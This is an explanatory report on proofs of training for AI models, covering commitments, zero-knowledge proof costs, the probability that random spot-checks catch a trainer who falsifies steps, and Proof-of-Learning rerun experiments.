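# Spot-checks and partial proofs of AI training runs

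## What a proof of training is and why a full one costs so much

A proof of training is evidence that lets an outsider check whether a machine learning model was trained the way its developer says. The trainer runs the training and makes claims about it, such as what data or how much computation it used. The verifier, who may be a client, an auditor, a regulator or a foreign state, checks those claims. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the strictest claim of this kind, that a particular model resulted from running a declared learning algorithm on a particular dataset.

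Customers, regulators and governments all have reasons to want such evidence. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a company sending private data to a fine-tuning service cannot see whether the service skipped part of the data or changed the settings. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10^25 arithmetic operations of training for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) notes that enforcement relies on what trainers report about themselves. The stakes are higher between states, since a government may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot tell whether a rival is doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that problem into checking that declared uses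 of computing power are accurate and compliant, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A proof of training helps only with the first task, because it cannot reveal an undeclared run in a hidden data center.

### One training step, and a run of many

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. Training changes them in small steps. Each step starts with a batch of data, which for a language model is a set of text passages. The forward pass runs the batch through the model's layers to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss function scores the predictions, giving a higher loss when the model assigned less probability to the tokens that actually followed. The backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Finally,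 the optimizer, a fixed rule such as AdamW, uses the gradient to compute new weights.

Liang and colleagues write the whole run as one formula applied over and over. In slightly simplified notation:

θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, gₜ, ηₜ, sₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights before step t, gₜ for the gradient of the loss on that step's batch, ηₜ for the learning rate (how far to move) and sₜ for the optimizer state. In AdamW, the state consists of running averages of past gradients. The run starts from weights θ₀ and ends with the released model θ_T. The same weights and batch can lead to different updates at different points in a run because the optimizer state can differ, so repeating a step requires the state as well.

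The output of each step is the input of the next. If every step is correct and starts where the previous one ended, the whole run is correct. A trainer can cheat by falsifying just one step. If they slip forbidden data into step 4,000 and compute every later step honestly, the data influence all the weights from then on, but the record contains only one false step. A frontier run involves millions of steps, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

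### Commitments, Merkle roots and checkpoints

Before checking anything, the verifier needs a record that the trainer cannot change without being detected. A commitment provides this record with a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Trainers usually make one with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The trainer can publish the string now and hand over the file later, and the verifier can then recompute the string and check that it matches. If outsiders might guess the file's contents, the trainer mixes in a secret random value before hashing.

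A plain hash has the drawback that the verifier needs the entire file to check any part of it. A Merkle tree removes this drawback. Take a dataset of four batches, A, B, C and D:

1. The trainer hashes each batch, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. The trainer hashes a and b together to get e, and c and d together to get f.
3. The trainer hashes e and f together to get r, the Merkle root, and publishes only r.

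Later the verifier asks to see batch C. The trainer hands over C along with d and e. The verifier hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get f, combines e with f, and compares the result with the published r. If the trainer had swapped C for something else, the result would not match r. Batches A, B and D stay secret. For a tree over a million batches, the trainer needs to supply only about 20 extra hashes for each batch it reveals.

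In the protocol that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, the trainer commits to a starting point by publishing a single hash before training begins. The hash combines a fingerprint of the model's architecture, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the initial weights. Later points in the run are fixed by checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and usually of the optimizer state. Saving a checkpoint after every step takes a great deal of storage. For a model of 405 billion parameters in a 16-bit format, each copy of the weights alone fills about 810 gigabytes, and a hundred copies fill 81 terabytes. Trainers therefore tend to save at intervals, and the steps between two consecutive checkpoints form a segment. A run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps has 100 segments. One Merkle root can bind the trainer to all the checkpoints.

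A commitment guarantees that the record stays the same, but not that it was true to begin with. A trainer can commit to invented checkpoints as easily as to genuine ones, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn of commitments that agree perfectly with one another but describe computations that never took place. Somebody still has to check that the declared steps lead from one checkpoint to the next.

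### Re-execution and zero-knowledge proofs

The straightforward check is re-execution. The verifier loads a checkpoint, reruns the recorded steps on the recorded batches, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Each step takes about as much computation to rerun as it did to run the first time.

This is difficult because the verifier must hold the weights, the optimizer state, the data, the code and any random seeds, which are among a trainer's most valuable secrets. Song (2026) similarly argues in *FlashProve-Next* that re-running a finished model works well for checking its answers if the verifier has the weights, the full context and the random seed, but that a customer of a closed model has none of them. For treaties, Baker and colleagues suggest getting around this with a small "trusted cluster" of computers. The verifier provides and secures the machines, while the trainer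 limits how much information can leave the building.

Rounding can also keep re-execution from matching the record exactly, even when the trainer was honest. Graphics processors (GPUs) add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on how the chip schedules its work, and a different order can round differently. The verifier can accept small differences, which makes some cheating possible, or require the trainer to use software that always computes in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that such software adds 1.6 to 8.2 percent to the running time of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

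In a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer does all the work and produces a cryptographic object that shows the computation was correct and discloses nothing else about its private inputs. The verifier needs only the commitments and the proof. Xia and colleagues describe the construction roughly as follows. The trainer first rewrites the computation as a large set of equations over a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime. The trainer then commits to the values of all the intermediate variables in those equations, which are called the witness. The verifier issues random challenges to test whether the committed values satisfy the equations.

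Much of the verifier's efficiency comes from a technique called sumcheck. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and every entry of a matrix product is a long sum. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of challenge and response, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a false total passes with only negligible probability. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the trainer instead proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.

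Checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds. For training, it can establish that the forward pass, backward pass and update of a step all ran on the committed data and weights. Xia and colleagues contrast this cryptographic guarantee with replay from checkpoints, which takes little compute but gives only a statistical guarantee. But the proof covers exactly the equations that went into it. Even if those equations tie the step to a committed dataset, they don't establish where that dataset came from.

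### The price of proving every step

The overhead figure most relevant to frontier training is an estimate of about 500,000 times the cost of the training itself, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute to Baker and colleagues. At that rate, proving a $100 million run, roughly what Llama 3.1 405B is thought to have cost, would cost $50 trillion. Proving a three-month run on the same hardware used for training would take about 125,000 years.

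Nobody has measured this overhead at frontier scale, and existing measurements cover much smaller or narrower computations. *zkDL* (2023) described its system as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), it takes under a second per update for a network of 10 million parameters, which is some 40,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen (2024) needs about 15 minutes for each training iteration of VGG-11, an image classifier. For programs in general, Rothblum, writing on the blog of the proof company Succinct, cites the cryptographer Justin Thaler for an overhead of ten thousand to a million times, a range that includes the estimate of 500,000. Specialized systems can have a lower overhead. Xia and colleagues put it at about 1,000 times for a step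 of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Even that ratio, if it held for a full run, would turn $100 million of training into $100 billion of proving, so the exact size of the estimate matters less than it might seem.

Several things slow down a full proof. AI chips are fast because they do arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proof systems use field elements of 31 to 256 bits, and one 256-bit multiplication requires many narrower ones. The witness is also enormous because it includes every activation and gradient. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues cite a total of about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory allocated across the layers, while the weights of such a model take up about 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. The trainer also has to commit to the witness, and proving a single 1.1-gigabyte polynomial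 with a hash-based scheme took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. When the witness doesn't fit in the chip's memory, moving it back and forth adds further delay.

Number formats cause a different kind of problem because they affect which computation is proved. Arithmetic in a finite field is exact, so the order of additions makes no difference. Training uses floating-point formats such as BF16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. In BF16 the next number after 256 is 258, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Exact integer arithmetic gives 258 either way. Writing rounding rules as equations adds computation to the proof, so most systems convert the model to integers and prove that version, which is not the computation the GPUs performed.

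Researchers disagree about how much this mismatch matters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues find it acceptable for inference, the running of a finished model, but not for training, where the proof is meant to show that a specific sequence of GPU operations took place. Song objects to it even for inference because, on long texts or where two candidate tokens are nearly tied, the integer version can produce a different answer from the one the customer received, leaving an honest provider without a valid proof. Training looks harder still, because each step starts from the rounded result of the previous one and small differences can grow over thousands of steps. A trainer could avoid the mismatch by training in integer arithmetic, but that would mean changing the training to suit the proof.

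Proofs of inference have come to require much less computation in the past year. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described them as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. For example, *zkComposer* (2026) reports that the zkGPT system took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the same machine generated in under a tenth of a second. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a committed model produced a given reply. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The proof took 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives about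 72 times across runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

FlashProve proves only forward passes, not the backward passes and optimizer updates used in training, and there are reasons to doubt that its cost ratio would carry over. It also relies on the weights staying fixed. Committing to them takes about 39 minutes, but *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one commitment then serves about 16 million requests. Full training changes the weights at every step, so the trainer would need a new commitment each time. Even if the ratio did carry over, proving a $100 million run would cost $7 billion or more.

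### Fewer steps, fewer stages, fewer layers

A full proof is infeasible for large runs, so the practical proposals check only part of the run. Anyone evaluating one of these proposals has to ask what a trainer could still do unseen.

A spot-check can greatly reduce the work by checking fewer steps. The verifier picks a few steps or segments at random, for re-execution or proof, only after the trainer has committed to the record of the whole run. For inference, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, committed to the record of a computation with a Merkle tree and opened only randomly chosen paths through it. This cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds on the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B. A trainer can still tamper with a handful of steps and hope that the sample misses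 them. The chance of detection depends on how many steps the trainer needs to falsify and how many the verifier samples.

A trainer can also prove fewer stages. VeriLoRA, a proof system for LoRA, needs two to four minutes per fine-tuning step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, and does not prove how the original weights were produced. The method of Liang and colleagues skips the training steps and proves how well the finished model performs on test data that the auditor picks after the trainer has committed to the weights. The amount of computation needed for the proof then no longer depends on the length of the run, but a trainer who used forbidden data, or far more computation than declared, could still produce a valid proof.

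The remaining way to save work is to check the computation in only some of a large model's dozens of layers and trust the rest. A trainer could then falsify the unchecked layers, which is easier if the choice of layers is predictable. Verifiers can also combine these methods. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor challenges selected steps of the run, and the proof for each step tests only a random sample of the operations inside it.

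## How likely random checks are to catch a cheating trainer

Suppose the verifier could check N units, where a unit is either a single training step or a whole segment, and the trainer has falsified m of them. The verifier checks n different units chosen at random. Assume for now that the verifier always recognises a false unit when checking it. The trainer then escapes detection only if none of the n units is false.

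### The chance of missing every false step

The verifier can choose n units out of N in C(N, n) ways, where C(N, n) = N! / (n! (N−n)!). Of those choices, C(N−m, n) contain honest units only. Every choice is equally likely, so the chance of missing all the tampering is

P(miss) = C(N−m, n) / C(N, n)

and the detection probability is 1 − P(miss). Following the draws one at a time gives the same answer. In a toy run of 10 steps with 2 false ones, the first draw lands on an honest step with probability 8/10. That leaves 7 honest steps among 9, and then 6 among 8. Three checks therefore miss both false steps with probability 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47 percent.

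In a long run, removing a few units hardly changes the odds for the next draw, and every draw misses with a probability close to 1 − m/N. This gives the approximation

P(miss) ≈ (1 − m/N)ⁿ

which slightly overstates the chance of missing, so a verifier who relies on it errs on the safe side. Setting the right-hand side equal to 1 − p and taking logarithms gives the number of checks needed for a detection probability p:

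n ≈ ln(1−p) / ln(1 − m/N)

Suppose a trainer falsified 10,000 steps in a run of one million, or 1 percent. For a 99 percent chance of detection, the formula gives ln(0.01) / ln(0.99) ≈ 458.2, so the verifier needs 459 checks. If only 1,000 steps are false (0.1 percent), even a 95 percent chance takes about 2,995 checks.

For a given number of random checks, the chance of catching a cheating trainer depends on the share of the run that is false, not on the run's length. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues made the same point about cloud storage in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, where a client wants to know whether a server still holds a file. If the server has corrupted 1 percent of the file's blocks, checking 460 random blocks has a more than 99 percent chance of detecting it, however large the file.

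A sampling rate therefore means little without the number of checks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a fine-tuning run divided into 1,000 blocks, 100 of which the provider has falsified. A client who checks 1 percent of the blocks makes 10 checks and has about a 65 percent chance of catching the provider. In a million-step run with the same share of false steps, checking 1 percent would mean 10,000 checks, which would almost certainly catch the provider.

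The approximation is inaccurate when very few units are false. If one step in a million is false, it gives about 4.6 million checks for a 99 percent chance of detection, which is more than the number of steps. With one false step, the exact formula gives a detection probability of n/N for n checks among N steps, so a 99 percent chance takes 990,000 checks.

| False steps in a run of 1,000,000 | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
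|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | 29 | 44 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 299 | 459 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 100 (0.01%) | about 29,500 | about 45,000 |
| 10 | about 259,000 | about 369,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 | 990,000 |

In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, worked out the formula for training runs. Berghoff simplifies the exact product to P(miss) ≈ e^(−mn/N). In one example, the trainer falsifies 5 of a run's 2,500 segments and the verifier reruns 50. The trainer then has about a 90 percent chance of escaping detection.

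After 459 clean random checks, the verifier can say with 99 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the steps are false. The probability that the trainer was honest also depends on how likely the trainer was to cheat in the first place, so the checks alone don't show that it is 99 percent. Several thousand false steps would still be compatible with the result.

### How few false steps a trainer needs

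Liu and Tsai (2026) state the general rule in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a study of whether outsiders can reproduce compressed model files from the original weights. In the notation used here, their bounds on the detection probability are

1 − e^(−nm/N) ≤ P(detect) ≤ nm/N

For 99 percent detection, the upper bound implies that the verifier needs at least 0.99·N/m checks, and the lower bound implies that 4.6·N/m are always enough. The number of checks grows in proportion to N/m, so a trainer who needs only a tenth as many false steps forces the verifier to run roughly ten times as many checks. Liu and Tsai conclude that spot-checks are weakest where detection matters most, and they prefer full recomputation for model files.

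A verifier with no hint about where to look can't beat this limit by choosing steps more cleverly. With n checks over N steps, the average probability that a step is checked is n/N, so at least one step has a probability of n/N or less. A cheating trainer who knows how the verifier picks steps will tamper there. Uniform sampling makes every step equally likely to be checked, so the trainer can't lower the risk by choosing a particular step.

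How small m can be depends on what the trainer wants to achieve, but Berghoff describes a way to hide a large deception in a single segment. The trainer stops at a checkpoint, secretly trains for as long as they like on whatever data they like, and records the result as the next checkpoint. The trainer logs an ordinary number of steps on ordinary data for that segment and trains honestly afterward, so only one segment is false, however much computation the secret training used.

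Such a jump may be detectable because the weights are likely to change more than they do in a normal segment. Berghoff suggests sampling segments with unusually large changes more often. The trainer can then doctor the neighbouring checkpoints to make the change look gradual. This helps the verifier somewhat by creating more false segments to catch, but if the smoothing succeeds, the sampling is effectively uniform again.

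Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a more hopeful calculation for a trainer who uses ten times as much data as declared. Nine out of ten training examples would then be missing from the committed dataset. If asked to show that a randomly chosen example belongs to that dataset, the trainer would fail nine times out of ten, and two requests would expose the trainer with 99 percent probability. But this assumes that the undeclared data are spread through the recorded steps. If they were packed into one false segment, as in Berghoff's attack, both requests would almost always miss them. To count extra steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely on separate devices that observe the traffic between the trainer's machines.

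In some kinds of training, a few false steps achieve little. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies training with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person's record. The method caps the influence of each training example and adds random noise. This somewhat reduces accuracy, so a trainer has a motive to cheat. In the paper's system, ordinary GPUs compute the gradients, while the weights stay in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can attest which program it ran. The trainer can therefore submit forged gradients but can't swap in different weights.

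In the attacks that Ge and colleagues tried, forging fewer than 50 steps brought little or no gain in accuracy. Fifty steps made up between 0.33 and 0.89 percent of their language-model runs. If a trainer must forge at least 50 steps to benefit, checking each step with a probability of 8.8 percent would catch the cheating 99 percent of the time. But that threshold comes from one family of attacks, and Ge and colleagues don't claim that all other sparse attacks would fail. For ordinary pretraining, where the trainer holds the weights, nobody has established a comparable minimum.

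### What the sampled checks cost

Let c be the cost of checking one step, as a multiple of the cost of running it. Then n checks cost

c·n/N

of the whole run. For the 459 checks that catch 1 percent tampering in a million steps, re-execution (c = 1) costs about 0.05 percent of the run. On a $100 million run, that is about $46,000. A proof system with c = 100 would cost 4.6 percent, or $4.6 million. At the estimated overhead of 500,000 for a full zero-knowledge proof of training, the same 459 checks would cost as much as 230 whole runs, or $23 billion. Proving just one step would cost half as much as the entire run. Sampling alone can't rescue a proof that expensive.

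For 99 percent detection, the N/m rule gives an n of about 4.6·N/m, as long as the sample is a small part of the run. The checks then take about 4.6·c/m times as much compute as the run, regardless of N. Checking therefore takes less compute than the run only if the trainer has falsified more than about 4.6·c steps. That threshold is 460 steps at c = 100 and 2.3 million at c = 500,000, which is more than the million-step run contains. To keep the 459 checks within 5 percent of that run's compute, a proof system would need an overhead of about 110 or less.

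Random proofs add more work relative to training when a run is short. A fine-tuning run may have only 10,000 steps, but catching 1 percent tampering still takes over 400 proofs. Even at the overhead of about 1,000 that Xia and colleagues report for LoRA fine-tuning, which is far below 500,000, these proofs would take more than 40 times as much compute as the fine-tuning.

The size of the unit also affects how much work the verifier must do, even for plain re-execution. Suppose the trainer of the million-step run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the verifier can only rerun whole segments. If the 10,000 false steps are scattered evenly, every segment contains some and a single check is enough. A careful trainer packs them into 10 segments instead. The false share is still 1 percent, but N is now 1,000 and m is 10. A 99 percent chance of detection then requires checking 368 segments,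 so the verifier has to rerun 37 percent of the training, compared with 0.05 percent when checking single steps. Jin and colleagues likewise find that smaller blocks improve detection at the same sampling rate.

The trainer can commit to a hash of the weights after every step and store the full weights only occasionally. When the verifier draws a step, the trainer reruns the training from the last checkpoint before it and hands over the weights that match the hash. Jin et al. and Peigné-Lefebvre et al. both allow for this. It works only if the rerun reproduces the original run bit for bit, and it shifts work to the trainer. If the trainer stores a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, rebuilding the weights for 459 random steps means repeating about a fifth of the run. Storing one every 100 steps reduces this to about 2 percent.

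### Conditions for a valid draw

All these probabilities assume that the trainer fixes the record of the entire run before learning anything about the draw. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) describe what can go wrong otherwise in *SciCheck*, a framework for verifying training runs in scientific research. The trainer commits to the checkpoints of one epoch (a full pass through the data) and then learns which of that epoch's segments the verifier will check. Because the verifier makes a fixed total number of draws, a trainer who has seen them all knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can fabricate it without risk.

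As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking every segment independently with a set probability, so that earlier draws give no information about later ones. Ge and colleagues do this for single steps. If the verifier checks each step with probability q, the chance of missing all m false steps is (1−q)ᵐ. With q at 459 in a million, 1 percent tampering again goes unnoticed in about one run in a hundred. Jin and colleagues still advise auditing after the run ends where possible, because a trainer who can watch audits in progress may learn how often the verifier checks and which parts of the run it favours.

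The trainer must also be unable to predict or influence the selection. Berghoff points out that a trainer who knows the selection in advance can hide changes in the other segments without risk. If the trainer's own Merkle root determines the selection, the trainer could alter a meaningless random value in the record, recompute the root, and repeat until the selection misses every false step. If the chance of escape is 1 percent, this takes about 100 attempts, each requiring no more than a few dozen hashes.

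Nguyen and colleagues propose choosing the sample with public randomness that doesn't exist until after the trainer's commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. In the protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor chooses a secret seed, publishes a commitment to it before training starts, and reveals the seed only after signing the finished record. The trainer can't foresee the sample, and the auditor can't adjust it after looking at the record. The trainer fails the audit if it doesn't produce the data for a selected step. If the auditor accepted a substitute step, the trainer could hide false steps by discarding their files.

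The segments must also join end to end and finish at the delivered model. Otherwise, a trainer could swap the weights between the end of one segment and the start of the next, and every segment would still pass because none would be false. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that *SciCheck* as described has this gap, so a trainer could commit to the segments of one run and submit the model from another. The verifier can close the gap with little computation by comparing the hash at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next, for all N segments, and comparing the last hash with that of the delivered model. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by recording each boundary once and using it for the blocks on both sides. With either method, any unexplained jump in the weights must fall inside a segment, where a check can find it. The starting weights need separate attention, because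 a trainer could begin an otherwise honest run from weights they had already trained in secret.

Finally, a check may miss tampering in the step it examines. If it detects such tampering with probability r, the chance that all n checks miss rises to about (1 − r·m/N)ⁿ, and the verifier needs about 1/r times as many checks. When r is one half, detecting 1 percent tampering takes 919 checks instead of 459. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, r is below 1 because the verifier also samples within each selected step, so a step with very few false numbers can pass.

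Rounding noise creates a worse problem, because changes smaller than the tolerance always pass. For those changes r is zero, so no number of checks will find them. Nguyen and colleagues saw a partly fabricated segment pass because its error was below a loose tolerance. Ge and colleagues treat the tolerance as a vulnerability, since a trainer can add a small push in the same direction at many steps. Their protocol classifies the discrepancy at each checked step as ordinary noise, ambiguous, or grounds for outright rejection. It also limits the running total of tolerated discrepancies. This bounds how much hidden change can accumulate, but the sampling formula applies only to discrepancies large enough to be rejected outright.

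### Why an encoded proof catches a single error

Random sampling will probably miss one false step in a million, but some cryptographic proofs let a verifier catch a single wrong bit by checking only a few places. In *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations*, Setty, Blumberg and Walfish (2011) explain that an audit of ordinary outputs is unlikely to catch a computer that alters one key bit, unless the audit covers nearly everything. They contrast this with a probabilistically checkable proof, a specially encoded record of a computation in which any error, however small, shows up almost wherever the verifier looks. According to Walfish and Blumberg (2015), in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, results in complexity theory imply that reading three random bits of a suitable encoding is enough for one test. A single test can still miss an error,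 so the verifier repeats it until the risk is negligible.

If a trainer falsifies only step 4,000 of a run, a random check will catch it only by testing that step. The verifier has no honest run to compare the later weights with, so it can only test whether each step follows from the one before it. Every step after 4,000 passes this test, even though the tampering affects all the later weights.

The encoding spreads the inconsistency. Walfish and Blumberg explain it with logic gates. An AND gate with inputs z₁ and z₂ and output z₃ has worked correctly exactly when z₃ − z₁·z₂ = 0. One can write any computation as a long list of such equations. Let e₁, e₂ and so on up to e_N be the left-hand sides, which are all zero if the computation was correct. In simplified form, the next move is to combine them into a single polynomial:

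Q(t) = e₁t + e₂t² + … + e_N·t^N

If every e is zero, Q(t) is zero for every t, but if any e is nonzero, Q(t) is zero for at most N values of t. With a million equations and t drawn at random from 10¹⁸ possible values, a false computation passes with probability at most one in a trillion, whether one equation fails or half of them do.

The verifier still has to find the value of Q at the chosen point without reading the whole record. It can't rely on a list of Q's values from the prover, because a dishonest prover would send all zeros. In the construction that Walfish and Blumberg describe, the prover instead encodes the recorded values in a huge table where each entry combines many of them. In the simplest version, the record consists of bits, and the table has one entry for every possible subset of them, giving whether the number of 1s in that subset is odd or even. A record of three bits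 has eight subsets. Flipping one bit changes the entry for every subset that includes it, which is exactly half the table. A second table does the same for products of pairs of values. The verifier can compute Q at the chosen point from one lookup in each table, and it uses a few extra lookups to test whether the tables have the right form.

For a record of only 100 bits, the first table would have about 10³⁰ entries, too many to write out. The prover instead commits to the rule that generates the entries and computes only those the verifier requests. Here too, the prover must not know the requests in advance, or it could prepare answers to fit them.

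An ordinary error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a reader can repair damage, would not do the same job for a training log. Ateniese and colleagues use such codes for stored files. The client encodes the file before handing it over, so the server can destroy data only by damaging many blocks, which random checks easily detect. This works because the client knows that the original file is correct. A trainer could encode a false log without introducing any errors for the checks to find. To prevent this, the encoding has to include the rules of the computation, as the polynomial does, and that requires a lot of extra computation. Setty and colleagues recall that their own earlier designs required too much computation by more than 11 orders of magnitude. Their 2011 prototype still needed 12·k times as much work to prove a multiplication of two k × k matrices as to perform it, or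 2,400 times as much for k = 200.

Modern zero-knowledge proofs require much less computation but rest on similar algebra, and their overhead is the c in the cost formula. They catch a single wrong number within a fully proved step, but choosing which steps to prove is still ordinary sampling from a log. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the theory of probabilistically checkable proofs as inspiration for testing random snapshots of a training run, but the theory's guarantee does not apply to their sampling of steps. Their security analysis gives a miss probability of about 0.004 percent for 1,000 sampled steps when 1 percent of the steps are false, but a detection probability of only about n/N for one carefully placed false step. In a million-step run, 1,000 proofs would find that step in about one audit out of a thousand. They note that proving every step and linking the proofs together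 would remove this gap, but the trainer would then incur the overhead c on all N steps.

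## Experiments that re-run sampled stretches of training

The formula for detection probability assumes a verifier who re-runs a false segment will recognise it as false. Researchers have been testing this assumption since 2021, mostly on models far smaller than commercial ones. The main difficulty is rounding noise, which means an honest verifier's rerun rarely matches an honest trainer's record exactly.

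### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of a training log that a verifier can check by re-running parts of the training. The log was meant for two uses. If two parties claim to own the same model, the one who trained it can produce the log as evidence. A company that spreads its training over untrusted machines can also use the log to check that each machine did its share of the work.

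The trainer logs:

- the weights at every k-th step;
- which training examples went into each batch;
- a hash of those examples;
- the settings, such as the architecture, loss function, optimizer and learning rate.

The trainer then encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

The verifier first checks the starting weights. Training from scratch begins with random weights drawn from a known distribution, so a statistical test checks whether the first logged weights fit that distribution. The weights of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, failed this test after an average of seven training steps, and those of the larger ResNet-50 failed after one. If the trainer started from an existing model, they must also supply a log for that model. This makes it harder to start an otherwise honest run from weights trained in secret.

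Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between each pair of consecutive checkpoints. In every epoch, they pick the Q segments with the largest movement. For each one, they load the first checkpoint, rerun the k steps on the logged batches, and measure the distance between their result and the next checkpoint. The log fails if any distance exceeds a tolerance δ.

Jia and colleagues chose the largest updates in order to catch a particular forgery. A thief takes someone else's finished model and fine-tunes it for one epoch, which gives a genuine log for the end of a run. The thief also trains a new model briefly from a random start, which gives a genuine log for the beginning. When the two logs are joined, the only false step is the one where the weights jump from one model to the other. In a run of 200 epochs with 390 steps each, a verifier who reran 200 random steps would have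 a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump. But the jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, so checking the largest update in each epoch was enough to find it.

A trainer who knows Q can get around this rule by taking Q genuine steps in each epoch at a very high learning rate, so that those steps use up all the verifier's checks. Jia and colleagues suggest raising Q, adding some random checks, or watching for the drop in the model's performance that such steps would probably cause. Like Berghoff's proposal to favour large changes, the rule helps most against a trainer who hasn't adapted to it.

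The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest rerun and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. To measure this gap, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 on standard sets of small images. They divided the largest rerun error by the average distance between two models trained independently on the same data, so a value near 1 means that the rerun differed from the original about as much as an independently trained model would.

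| What the verifier reran | Error, ResNet-20 | Error, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps, each from its own checkpoint | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run from the same starting weights | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with the software's deterministic setting | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and batches therefore produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. The deterministic setting helped with ResNet-20, but it slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. It did not help with ResNet-50. Reruns of single steps stayed close to the record because the errors had no time to grow. The same researchers' short summary of the work, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), puts δ at about a hundredth of the distance between independent models.

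Longer segments need fewer stored checkpoints, but they accumulate more noise and take longer to rerun. Jia and colleagues found that even with one checkpoint per epoch, the error stayed well below that of an unrelated model. The computation needed for checking is a bigger obstacle. With 390 steps per epoch, a verifier who reruns one segment from every epoch repeats about 3 percent of the training if segments are 12 steps long, and all of it if each segment lasts a whole epoch.

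Jia and colleagues also argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as honest training, based partly on experiments and partly on conjecture. Later work produced forged logs that passed the check and took less computation than training.

### Why two honest runs differ

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, in 32-bit formats as well as in BF16. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding them in that order gives 0.200000002980, while adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then −0.1 gives 0.200000017881. The difference is less than one part in ten million, but a training step contains an enormous number of additions, and every later step builds on the result.

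The order of additions depends on the hardware. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads, each of which adds up one part. Chips differ in the number and size of their computing units, so they divide the same sum differently. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change which part is ready first. In a large run, the trainer also splits sums across many GPUs, so changing the number of GPUs changes the order.

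Narrow number formats make this worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the language model Qwen3-8B on four GPUs instead of two and left everything else the same. The switch changed 18 times as many predicted tokens in the 4-bit format MXFP4 as in the 16-bit format BF16.

Chips can also produce different results for reasons unrelated to order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that hardware can round either once or twice when computing a × b + c. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Random numbers can differ too, even with the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues tested a standard PyTorch function on five types of Nvidia GPU. It generated identical random numbers on all of them for requests of up to 40,960 values, but at 40,961 values, one of the older cards produced different numbers from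 the rest.

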